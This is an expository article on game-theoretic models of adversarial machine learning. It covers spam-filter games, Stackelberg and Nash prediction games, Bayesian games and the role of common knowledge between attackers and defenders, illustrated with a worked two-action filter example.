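# Game-theoretic models of adversarial machine learning without common knowledge

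## Attackers, defenders and equilibrium in machine learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems whose data come partly from people who want them to err. Spam filters, malware detectors and fraud models are classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to assign a label to each new case. Most training methods assume that new cases follow the same probability distribution as the old ones. Spammers and fraudsters deliberately break that assumption in ways that depend on the classifier, so methods that only track gradual change in the data do not solve the problem.

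Researchers have mostly analysed the contest between attackers and defenders with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The defender trains or runs the model, and the attacker changes data to make it err. The analyst looks for an equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither side would want to change its own plan if the other side kept to its plan. To do this, the analyst has to assume that each side knows a good deal about the other's aims and beliefs, but in security both sides work to hide these. Other frameworks try to do without this knowledge.

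### Evasion, poisoning and strategic classification

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, give the example of a fraudster who learns that one very large payment tends to trigger an alarm and makes several smaller payments instead. They also tested a spam filter against a simulated attacker who added to each spam message one word that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. The filter's accuracy fell from 0.886 to 0.761, and the share of spam it missed rose from 0.19 to 0.50, though this last figure varied widely between random splits of the data.

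Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes evasion as an optimisation problem. Let f be the model, x the original input, t the label the attacker wants, and ℓ a measure of how far the model's output is from t. He chooses a change δ to

minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), t) subject to k(δ) ≤ B,

where k(δ) is the cost of the change and B his budget. The cost function is the weak point. Researchers usually take a simple measure of distance between the two inputs, although, as Vorobeychik concedes, this misses constraints that real attackers face, such as keeping a piece of malware working after the edit.

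A poisoning attack comes earlier, in the training data. Suppose that a mail service retrains its filter every night on the messages its users have marked as spam or not spam. A spammer who opens a few hundred accounts and marks his own advertisements "not spam" is teaching the filter to let them through. Formally, he turns the data set D into D′ so as to

maximise U(θ(D′)) − k(D, D′), where θ(D′) minimises the training loss on D′.

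Here θ(D′) stands for the parameters that the defender's training procedure will produce, and U for their value to the attacker. Because one optimisation is nested inside another, the problem is much harder to solve than evasion, so researchers often assume a simple (convex) learning problem. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) uses the older names "causative" for attacks on training data and "exploratory" for attacks on a finished model. The games below all concern evasion.

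People also adapt to classifiers without any malice. When a college admits applicants by a formula, those just below the line have a reason to pay for test preparation. In strategic classification, the people being classified can change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. The applicant looks for a change δ with f(x + δ) = "admit" and k(δ) within his budget, which is the evasion problem again. Vorobeychik argues that the two fields share their mathematics and differ mainly in the cost functions they usually use. He holds that this is so even if an applicant wants a place rather than an error, and his gain is not the college's loss, because maximum error was only ever a stand-in for what attackers want, and defences built by training on simulated manipulations do not depend on the motive. This holds for the attacker's problem, but the defender's aims can still differ. A college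 may be glad if applicants respond to its formula by studying, while a mail service does not want spammers to disguise their spam better.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned spam filtering into a game between a classifier C and an attacker who replaces each spam message x by a version A(x). He cannot touch legitimate mail. With P(x, y) as the probability of a message x with true class y, the two sides maximise

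defender: Σ P(x, y) · ( U(C(A(x)), y) − cost of the features she measures )

attacker: Σ P(x, y) · ( V(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ).

U and V are the values of each verdict to the two players, and W is the utility the attacker loses by making the change. A rational attacker therefore stops editing once this loss exceeds the value of delivery.

Dalvi and colleagues chose not to solve their game for an equilibrium. They could prove that one exists, and find it efficiently, only in a special case where every possible change costs either one unit or an infinite amount. In general, there are too many classifiers to search. Five yes-or-no features already give 32 possible messages and 2³², or about four billion, ways of labelling them. They also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally, and the theory gives no guidance when the opponent does not. This objection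 has outlasted the computational one.

What they computed instead was one round of moves. The defender starts with naive Bayes, a standard filter that gives each word a score (the logarithm of how much likelier it is in spam than in legitimate mail), adds up the scores and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. The attacker then looks for the cheapest set of word changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth to him. This is a version of the knapsack problem, hard in the worst case but quick to solve approximately. Finally the defender works backwards. On seeing a message x′ she asks which original spam messages the attacker would have turned into x′, and replaces the old probability of x′ among spam by

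P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x′.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. A delivered spam message was worth 20 to the attacker, and each added word carried a penalty of 1. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages without an attack and all 481 once the attacker added words. Under the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker could only swap words for synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware filter missed 164. These are large gains, but the simulated attacker was exactly the one the defender's algorithm assumed, including the penalty for each change. The paper states that it assumes each player knows all of the other's parameters. Dalvi and colleagues thought this was unlikely to hold in practice, but defended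 it by arguing that each side can usually make a rough guess.

Dalvi and colleagues also tried to continue the game past the first round. The attacker padded his spam with innocent-looking words until the retrained filter associated them with spam. He then dropped those words, and after another retraining they looked innocent again. The defender's utility kept alternating between two values. Dasgupta and Collins describe both players in this work as following a Nash equilibrium, but Dalvi and colleagues left open whether equilibria exist in general and what form they take.

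In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected to a different assumption, that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, which they called unrealistic. They studied an attacker who has to learn about the filter by sending it test messages. Dasgupta and Collins report that this attacker needed a few thousand queries to find disguises within 17% of the lowest possible cost. Assuming perfect knowledge may therefore be a tolerable approximation where queries are easy to send, but the defender has no comparable way to query the attacker's costs.

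### Stackelberg and Nash prediction games

In Dalvi and colleagues' procedure, each reply in the chain is a best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other side does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. This concept suits players who choose at the same time, or at least without seeing each other's choice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side commits first, foreseeing that the other will observe the commitment and best respond.

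A group around Tobias Scheffer at the University of Potsdam worked out both versions for filters that score a message by a weighted sum. Let w be the defender's weights, x₁ to xₙ the training messages as lists of numbers, yᵢ their true labels, and Z = (z₁, …, zₙ) the messages as they look after the sender has changed them. In slightly simplified notation the defender's cost F and the sender's cost G are

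F(w, Z) = Σ aᵢ ℓ(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ/2) ‖w‖²

G(w, Z) = Σ bᵢ m(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (σ/2n) Σ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The first term of both F and G is a weighted sum of losses from the filter's verdicts, with ℓ for the defender's loss and m for the sender's. The second term of F penalises extreme weights to reduce overfitting. The second term of G penalises the sender for changing messages, and a larger σ makes this penalty heavier. F and G need not be opposites. A fraudster's aim of making a profit, for example, is not the exact opposite of a mail provider's aim of catching spam without losing real mail. A defender who assumes that the sender only wants to do harm can end up needlessly cautious.

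Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, let the defender move first. Her problem is to

minimise over w the largest F(w, Z) among all Z in R(w), where R(w) is the set of Z that minimise G(w, Z).

The word "largest" matters only when the sender has several equally good replies, in which case she assumes he picks the one that hurts her most. Nested problems like this are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear, so no efficient general method is known. Brückner and Scheffer found that if the sender's loss is smooth and convex and he can move messages freely in feature space, his best reply is unique and shifts each message along the direction of w. The nested problem then reduces to a single optimization problem, which standard software can solve at least to a local optimum.

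In the simplest case, the sender just wants a low spam score and all messages have equal weight. Setting the derivative of G to zero gives zᵢ = xᵢ − w/σ, so every score drops by κ = ‖w‖²/σ. The defender allows for this drop in advance. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates the two classes by a margin, normally requires a margin of 1 on both sides, but hers requires 1 + κ on the spam side and 1 − κ on the other. As σ grows and disguise becomes harder, κ shrinks to zero and her classifier becomes the ordinary one.

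Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, treated the simultaneous game with the same costs. They look for a pair (ŵ, Ẑ) such that

F(ŵ, Ẑ) ≤ F(w, Ẑ) for every w, and G(ŵ, Ẑ) ≤ G(ŵ, Z) for every Z.

They hold that playing such an equilibrium is rational only if the players act simultaneously, both have full knowledge of the two cost functions and the available actions, each minimises its own costs, and the equilibrium is unique. If there are two equilibria and each side follows a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either. At least one equilibrium exists when the losses are convex and smooth, the penalty terms are strongly convex, and the sets of actions are closed, bounded and convex. For the equilibrium to be unique, the two losses must also have the same curvature, and the combined penalties must be strong enough;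 for the equally weighted logistic version, ρ ≥ 1/σ suffices. In their trials, runs from different starting points still reached the same solution when this bound was violated by a factor of up to four. With larger violations, some runs reached different equilibria or none.

The choice between the Stackelberg and Nash models depends on what the attacker can see. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a spammer can test messages against the filter before sending them in bulk, and so moves second, as the follower in a Stackelberg game. A year later Brückner and colleagues called the assumption of full disclosure a pessimistic approximation, since mail providers and card companies do not publish their defences. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old messages from four collections of real mail, tested them on later messages, and counted the comparisons in which one method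 was significantly better than another. The logistic Stackelberg filter beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times. Against the Nash filter it won 16 times and lost 14. Modelling an attacker helped much more than getting the order of moves right, but its advantage shrank as the training sample grew.

Preparing for an attacker can also make a filter perform worse when no attack comes. Brückner and colleagues simulated senders who either left their mail unchanged or played the equilibrium strategy. They scored filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags. On mail from a commercial provider, the Nash filter scored 0.925 against the equilibrium sender and 0.924 against the passive one, while ordinary logistic regression scored 0.912 and 0.957. So on this collection the Nash filter lost more against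 the passive sender than it gained against the strategic one. To know which sender she faces, the defender needs σ, the sender's cost of changing his mail. The authors could not estimate σ, because its value made almost no difference to performance on the newest mail they had set aside for tuning. They concluded that estimating it is difficult without labelled data from after the attack or some further knowledge of the sender.

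### Mutual and common knowledge

"Full knowledge of both cost functions" can mean either mutual knowledge or common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has privately heard that the instructor will be late. The delay is mutual knowledge, but each student may think that only she knows, and it becomes common knowledge once somebody says it aloud to the class.

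The extra layers of knowledge about the other player's knowledge matter when a player has to predict what the other player predicts. In a two-move game, a defender who moves first needs to know only two things about the attacker, his payoffs and that he will act on them. The attacker only has to observe her filter and know his own payoffs. When they move simultaneously, neither can observe the other's choice, so her best filter depends on what she expects him to send, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her filter, and so on. Such reasoning usually starts by assuming common knowledge of the payoffs and of both players' rationality, though this does not always lead to a single answer. Bayesian games, in which each player has only probabilities for the other's payoffs, normally assume that those probabilities are common knowledge.

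### The filter example

A game with two actions for each player is enough to illustrate these ideas and small enough to solve again under other assumptions. The numbers are invented. A defender sets her spam filter to lenient (L) or strict (S). An attacker sends his message plain (N) or disguised (D), and disguising it lowers his payoff by c. A message that passes the filter raises his payoff by 1 and lowers hers by 1. The strict setting lowers her payoff by a further 0.35, whatever he does, because it blocks some legitimate mail.

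| Filter | Message | Chance that spam passes | Defender's loss | Attacker's payoff | Attacker's payoff if c = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | N | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| L | D | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 − c | 0.45 |
| S | N | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S | D | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 − c | 0.05 |

Under the lenient filter, disguise raises the attacker's chance of getting through from 0.4 to 0.9, so he disguises if c is below 0.5. Under the strict filter, it raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.5, so he disguises if c is below 0.4. If c is below 0.4, he always disguises, and the defender does better with the strict filter, with a loss of 0.85. If c is above 0.5, he never disguises, and she does better with the lenient filter, with a loss of 0.40. If c is between the two thresholds, for example 0.45, he disguises only if she uses the lenient filter.

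Suppose first that she commits to a setting and he sees it. If she picks L, he disguises the message, because that gives him 0.45 rather than 0.40, and she loses 0.90. If she picks S, he sends the message plain, because that gives him 0.10 rather than 0.05, and she loses 0.45. The Stackelberg solution in pure settings (one setting, no randomising) is therefore S, because the strict setting reduces her loss by removing his incentive to disguise the message.

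If the attacker and defender choose simultaneously, no pair of fixed actions is stable. Against L, the attacker prefers to disguise his messages. The defender then prefers S, which gives her a loss of 0.85 instead of 0.90. Against S, he returns to plain messages, and she then prefers L, which gives her a loss of 0.40 instead of 0.45 and restarts the cycle. A defender who keeps retraining against the latest attack repeats this cycle forever, and her loss after each adjustment alternates between 0.40 and 0.85, much as the utility did in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game.

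The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability that she is lenient and q the probability that he disguises. He will randomise only if both actions give him the same expected payoff, so the average gain in delivery from disguise must equal the 0.45 that disguise subtracts from his payoff: 0.5p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.45, which gives p = 0.5. She will randomise only if both settings give her the same expected loss: 0.40 + 0.50q = 0.45 + 0.40q, which gives q = 0.5. At equilibrium, her expected loss is 0.65 and his expected payoff is 0.25.

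The defender loses 0.20 more than in the sequential game, although the payoffs are the same, because the attacker can no longer see her filter. In the sequential game, he sees that the filter is strict and gives up on disguise. Here she is tempted to relax the filter, and because he knows this, he disguises half the time. If he could observe her probabilities but not the particular draw, she would do slightly better than in the sequential game by being lenient just under half the time. He would then send everything undisguised, and her loss would be close to 0.425.

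In the mixed equilibrium, each player also needs to know the other's cost, because each one's probabilities depend on that cost and not on their own. For c, the attacker's cost, between 0.4 and 0.5, the defender is lenient with probability p = 10c − 4. If s is her cost of strictness, 0.35 here, then for s between 0.3 and 0.4 the attacker disguises with probability q = 10s − 3. An error of 0.03 in the defender's estimate of c changes her probability of leniency from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2.

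## What equilibrium analysis requires the players to know

With only two players, neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibrium requires common knowledge. Critics therefore overstate the problem when they object, as they often do, that equilibrium models need common knowledge which attackers and defenders do not have. The two equilibria rest on different assumptions, but both sets are still hard to satisfy in security.

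### Knowledge in the sequential game

In the sequential game, the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs, but neither side has to know what the other knows. A mistake about those payoffs can greatly increase her loss. Suppose that in the filter example, disguising his message lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.45, but the defender estimates 0.55. She concludes that he will never disguise it, chooses the lenient setting and expects to lose 0.40. He sees the lenient filter and disguises his message, so she loses 0.90. With the strict setting she would have lost 0.45. The opposite mistake is much less harmful. If the true figure is 0.55 and she estimates 0.45, she chooses the strict setting and loses 0.45, instead of the 0.40 she would have lost with the lenient one.

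Announcing a random strategy makes her vulnerable to smaller errors in her estimate of c. If she thinks c is 0.45, she can expect to bring her loss close to 0.425 by being lenient just under half the time, but this works only because the attacker is then almost indifferent between plain and disguised messages. If c is actually 0.44, he disguises his messages and her loss doubles.

| True cost of disguise | Loss if always lenient | Loss if always strict | Loss if lenient just under half the time |
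|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.85 | about 0.875 |
| 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.45 | about 0.875 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | about 0.425 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 | about 0.425 |

The problem extends beyond this example. The best random strategy to commit to usually leaves the attacker close to indifferent, so a small error in the defender's estimate of his payoffs can change what he does. Such errors also affect trained filters, though less abruptly. In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filter, the defender expects disguise to lower each spam score by ‖w‖²/σ. If she thinks σ is twice its true value, she allows for only half the real drop. Brückner and colleagues could not estimate σ from the mail they had.

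### Conditions for Nash equilibrium

When the two sides choose simultaneously, each has to form a belief about the other's choice. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players have to know for those beliefs to form an equilibrium. In the easy case they start with, each player is rational, knows his own payoffs and knows what the other will do. Their choices are then a Nash equilibrium, since each is a best response to the other. Neither player has to know anything about the other's payoffs or rationality. This case does not cover the filter example, where no pair of fixed actions is stable.

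For mixed equilibria, Aumann and Brandenburger give up the idea that players toss coins. Each player picks one definite action, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about it. They call this uncertainty a conjecture. Their theorem for two players has three conditions:

- both players know both payoff functions;
- each knows that the other is rational, meaning that he maximises his expected payoff given his beliefs;
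- each knows the other's conjecture.

The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. "Knowing" here means assigning probability 1, and mutual knowledge is enough throughout.

The filter example shows how the proof works. Let p be the probability that the attacker assigns to the lenient setting, and q the probability that the defender assigns to disguise. Suppose the attacker considers both settings possible. He knows that the defender is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture q, so he would rule out any setting that was not a best response to q. Both settings must therefore give her the same expected loss. This happens only at the equilibrium value, q = 0.5. The same reasoning from the defender's side gives p = 0.5. The argument does not use what the attacker knows about the defender's knowledge of him.

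Aumann wrote in 1987 that all of game theory rests on common knowledge of the model. In the 1995 paper, he and Brandenburger retract this and say that nothing about the real world has to be common knowledge among the players. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little, or perhaps by trial and error. But a defender who expects both sides to reason their way to an equilibrium does need the conditions. For example, the theorem fails if the players are rational but do not know this of each other.

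The conditions are stronger when there are three or more players, as when a mail service faces two spammers. Aumann and Brandenburger then require the players to have a common prior, so that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. The players must still know all the payoffs and that the others are rational, but their conjectures must now be common knowledge.

An example in the paper shows that mutual knowledge of the conjectures would not be enough. Two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A third player chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. In the only equilibrium, the coins are independent and match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and he takes the 2. Aumann and Brandenburger construct beliefs under which each coin looks fair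 on its own, but the third player thinks the two match with probability 3/4, so the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. All three players share a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and each knows the others' conjectures, yet their conjectures are not an equilibrium.

In a contest between one defender and one attacker, the premise to examine is mutual knowledge of payoffs, rationality and conjectures. Knowledge of conjectures is perhaps the strangest of the three, because it means knowing what somebody else thinks. Aumann and Brandenburger defend it with the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics about how customers bargain, and she knows them, so she knows what he expects of her. They add that they do not want to make too much of this example. Spammers might similarly learn what defenders expect by reading a security company's published report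 on current attacks, but a spammer has good reason to hide what he expects of the filter.

The defender's loss can depend on what the attacker thinks she believes. Suppose again that she believes c is 0.55 when it is 0.45, and that he cannot see her filter. She chooses the lenient setting. If he assumes that she knows the true value of c, he expects the mixed equilibrium and disguises half the time, and she loses 0.65. If he knows about her mistake, he always disguises, and she loses 0.90. Both players' payoff functions and her filter are the same in the two cases, and only his belief about her belief differs.

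### What attackers know about the defence

*Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence about what attackers know. Its authors work at universities and at companies including Meta. The title refers to the standard research attack, which uses the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most changes the output. An attacker has to know the model to compute its gradient exactly.

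Facebook's defence against spam shows how little a spammer may be able to observe. The first of its four layers looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines content. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked him, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Lowd and Meek's attacker learned about the filter by sending many test messages, but Facebook's first layer stops a spammer from sending many in a short time. The attacker in the Stackelberg model sees the defender's choice, whereas this spammer gets at most noisy and delayed information about it.

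Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for signs of gradient-based attacks among phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. They started with 9,174 pages that a commercial detector had classified with low confidence in July 2022. Two of the authors reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been built to evade the detector. These used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) or cropping it (20). The authors could not rule out that some attackers had computed gradients, but thought it unlikely when such simple methods worked. The sample leaves out pages that the detector classified as genuine with high confidence, which would include the most skilful attacks.

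If blurring a logo is enough to evade detection, it may well be a rational attacker's best response. But the defender has to know which tricks take the attacker little effort. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, teams had to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but still looked the same. Four teams fully succeeded. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, sent the detectors 320 queries, the third-placed entrant sent 608, and the fourth-placed team sent 9,982.

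The winners' attack used the fewest queries. But they took all 42 days of the contest, while the third-placed entrant, working alone, finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' work, because they chose to wait and watch the others, but they also needed detailed knowledge of how web pages are built. The fourth team made many queries, but these were automated and probably took little effort. A defender who writes down a cost function for the attacker has to choose between queries, time and expertise, and her ranking of likely attacks may depend on that choice. Researchers do not always discuss such costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% never mentioned economics.

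Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what an attacker gains from knowing whether the defender has protected her model against altered inputs. They studied attackers who cannot query the target model. Such an attacker builds an altered image using his own model, called a surrogate, and hopes the image will also fool the target. He can use a protected or unprotected surrogate.

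The experiment covered nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, 18 of which served as surrogates. It used two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and ImageNet with 1,000. The figures below are the targets' average error rates across the nine attacks, taken from the short version that Fenaux and colleagues published and from the fuller paper.

| Images | Attacker's surrogate | Error of unprotected targets | Error of protected targets |
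|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | unprotected | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | protected | 25.3% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | no attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | unprotected | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | protected | 31.3% | 32.3% |

On average, attackers did better when their surrogate matched the target, with both protected or both unprotected. To measure how much it helps an attacker to know which kind the target is, the authors compared two zero-sum games, in which the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss. In one, both sides choose simultaneously, and in the other the attacker first sees whether the model is protected. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the defender uses an unprotected model 21.5% of the time at the simultaneous game's equilibrium, and the error rate is 36.07%. If the attacker can see which kind of model the defender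 is using, the defender's best choice is a protected model, and the error rate is 36.41%.

Seeing the choice helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image set, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, seeing the choice helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not help on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. Their figures support this, but the harm is small and arises partly because their game requires a defender who discloses to commit to one kind of model. If she could publish her probabilities and keep secret which kind she drew, she would lose nothing by disclosing, because in a two-player zero-sum game her equilibrium strategy guarantees her the same result even against an attacker who knows it.

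The comparison also assumes that the attacker plays the equilibrium when he has no information. A less careful attacker would gain more from disclosure. Many published benchmarks use only unprotected surrogates, and an attacker who does the same raises the error of a protected CIFAR-10 model by 2.5 points on average. If he learned that the model was protected and switched surrogates, he would raise it by 8.1 points.

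### Bayesian games and the common prior

The standard way to model players who do not know each other's payoffs comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced it in 1967. Each player has a type, which stands for everything that he knows privately, such as his costs. The model begins with a random draw of types from a probability distribution, the prior, and each player learns only his own type. A strategy is now a plan that gives an action for every type the player might have. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each type of each player maximises his expected payoff given the others' plans. For player i with type tᵢ and an opponent j who follows plan sⱼ, the action aᵢ has to

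maximise Σ P(tⱼ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, sⱼ(tⱼ), tᵢ), summed over the opponent's possible types tⱼ.

In the filter example, let the attacker's cost of disguise be 0.45 with probability r and 0.55 otherwise. If the defender moves first and the attacker sees her choice, her expected loss under the lenient setting is 0.40 + 0.50r, because only the low-cost type disguises. Under the strict setting it is 0.45, because neither type disguises. She should be lenient only if r is below 0.1. So a defender whose best guess is 0.55 should still choose the strict setting unless she is more than 90% sure that the guess is right.

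If they choose simultaneously, the high-cost type never disguises, and the low-cost type disguises if he expects her to be lenient more than half the time. When r is below 0.5, disguise is too rare to justify the strict setting, so she is lenient, the low-cost type always disguises, and she loses 0.40 + 0.50r. When r is above 0.5, she is lenient half the time, the low-cost type disguises with probability 0.5/r, and she loses 0.65.

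Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, brought this approach to adversarial learning. In regression, the model predicts a number, for example a risk score, and the attacker wants particular predictions. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, set out the game in detail. In its quadratic version, with w for the defender's weights, xᵢ for the original inputs, xᵢ′ for the altered ones and tᵢ for the predictions he wants, the attacker

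minimises Σ vᵢ (w·xᵢ′ − tᵢ)² + Σ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖².

The number vᵢ says how much he cares about prediction i compared with the effort of changing the input. He knows these numbers, and the defender has only a prior over them. Setting the derivative to zero shows that he moves each prediction part of the way from its honest value w·xᵢ to his target tᵢ. The fraction of the distance that he covers is

vᵢ‖w‖² / (1 + vᵢ‖w‖²).

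The defender chooses w to minimise her expected squared error over the possible values of the vᵢ, plus a penalty on large weights. At a Bayesian equilibrium, w is her best response to the attacker's plan, and his plan is the best response to w for every value of the vᵢ.

Averaging over the prior can give a different result from inserting a best estimate. Suppose that vᵢ‖w‖² is equally likely to be 0 or 8. The attacker then moves the prediction either not at all or 8/9 of the way, an average of 0.44 of the way. A defender who put the mean value of 4 into the formula would expect the attacker to move it 0.8 of the way.

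Großhans and colleagues derived conditions under which this game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, and gave an algorithm for finding it. In experiments, they compared the equilibrium strategy with the Nash strategy, the worst-case strategy and ordinary linear regression. Guo and colleagues point out that the uniqueness conditions cover only quadratic costs and that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. They extended the existence and uniqueness results to a wider class of smooth, convex costs, and proposed algorithms that provably converge in two special cases.

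The model's mathematics is sounder than its assumption about what the players know. The attacker does not see w, so he has to work it out from the defender's problem. Her prior is part of that problem, so he has to know the prior. She has to know that he knows it, because her best w depends on his plan. According to Guo and colleagues, Harsanyi's proof that an equilibrium exists assumes a common prior and common knowledge of that prior. The players can therefore be uncertain about each other's payoffs, but the probabilities of those payoffs must be common knowledge.

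The filter example shows what can go wrong without common knowledge. Suppose r is 0.6 and both players choose simultaneously. With common knowledge of r, the low-cost attacker disguises his message with probability 5/6, and the defender chooses the lenient setting half the time. Now suppose the defender thinks the attacker believes r is 0.3. She then expects every low-cost attacker to disguise his message, because he will think she is lenient. Her loss would be 0.69 with the strict setting and 0.70 with the lenient one, so she chooses the strict setting. If the low-cost attacker guesses her reasoning, he will send his message undisguised.

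One technical reply to this objection is that a type can, in principle, include everything a player believes about the other's beliefs, and about beliefs at every further level. Aumann and Brandenburger note that a sufficiently rich model of this kind can always count as common knowledge, because it is only a language for describing what the players believe. But this does not help a defender who uses a small model with a single r, or one prior over the vᵢ. To use the rich model, she would have to specify all the further levels of belief herself. Even in the rich model, a common prior is an additional assumption, since it rules out players who simply disagree.

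None of this matters in the sequential game, because the attacker can see the filter and doesn't need to know r. When he can't see it, the defender needs another way to predict what he will do. Adversarial risk analysis uses her probabilities without requiring that he hold the same ones.

### Nearly common knowledge

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, shows that the outcome can change considerably when knowledge is almost common rather than common. Two players on the same side each choose between actions A and B. In ordinary circumstances, both gain 1 if they both choose A. In unusual circumstances, which arise with probability 0.4, say, both gain 1 if they both choose B. In either case, a player who chooses B alone loses 2. All other payoffs are zero.

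Only the first player can see which circumstances hold. If they are unusual, her computer sends a message to the second player's computer. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many messages his or her own computer has sent.

If the unusual circumstances were common knowledge, both players choosing B would be an equilibrium. With the messages, it never happens in any equilibrium where the first player chooses A in ordinary circumstances. The argument goes step by step:

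- The second player, if he has received nothing, is more than 99% sure that circumstances are ordinary and that she will choose A. He chooses A.
- Suppose that the first player's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message was lost or the confirmation was. The message had to arrive before the confirmation could go astray, so the first possibility is slightly more likely, with probability 1/1.99, or about 0.503. In that case he will choose A. Choosing B would bring her at most 0.497 − 2 × 0.503, which is about −0.51, so she too chooses A.
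- A player whose computer has sent any larger number of messages is in the same position. It is slightly more likely than not that the last one was lost, and that the other player will therefore choose A.

After fifty messages, both players know that circumstances are unusual, and each knows that the other knows it, through more levels than any real person would follow. They still both choose A and gain nothing.

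It is less clear how much this matters for attackers and defenders. Rubinstein's players want to coordinate and are afraid of acting alone. In the filter example, a small doubt changes little. If c is 0.45 with probability 0.99, the low-cost attacker disguises with probability 0.505 rather than 0.5, and the defender's loss remains 0.65. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, also in 1989, identified an approximation to common knowledge that works in general, in which everyone is nearly certain of the fact, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on at every level. The mail game doesn't meet this condition because each player gives barely even odds to the arrival of the last message. Several mail providers who have to block a network together or not at all may be in a similar position to Rubinstein's players, though a single defender facing a single spammer usually isn't.

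### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

Players who know everything they need may still be unable to compute the equilibrium. Guo and colleagues cite the result that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in two-player games. This means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it may take very long. No efficient algorithm for these hardest problems is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This weakens the case for expecting the attacker to play an equilibrium strategy, at least in large games that are not zero-sum, because he may not be able to find one either.

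An optimal commitment is easier to compute. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader in a two-player game can find the best random strategy to commit to in time polynomial in the number of actions. For each of the follower's actions, she solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, to find the strategy that minimises her loss among those that make this action his best response. She then picks the strategy with the smallest loss.

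In the filter example with c = 0.45, the defender solves two programs. For a plain message, she minimises 0.40p + 0.45(1 − p) subject to 0.5p + 0.4(1 − p) ≤ 0.45, which gives p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.425. For a disguised message, she minimises 0.90p + 0.85(1 − p) with the inequality reversed, which again gives p = 0.5 but a loss of 0.875. She therefore commits to p = 0.5 and relies on the indifferent attacker to send his message plain, or sets p slightly below 0.5 so that he strictly prefers to.

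The method is efficient only relative to the number of actions, and Dalvi and colleagues' game had far too many classifiers to list. Brückner and Scheffer avoided listing them by restricting the defender to weighted sums and using calculus.

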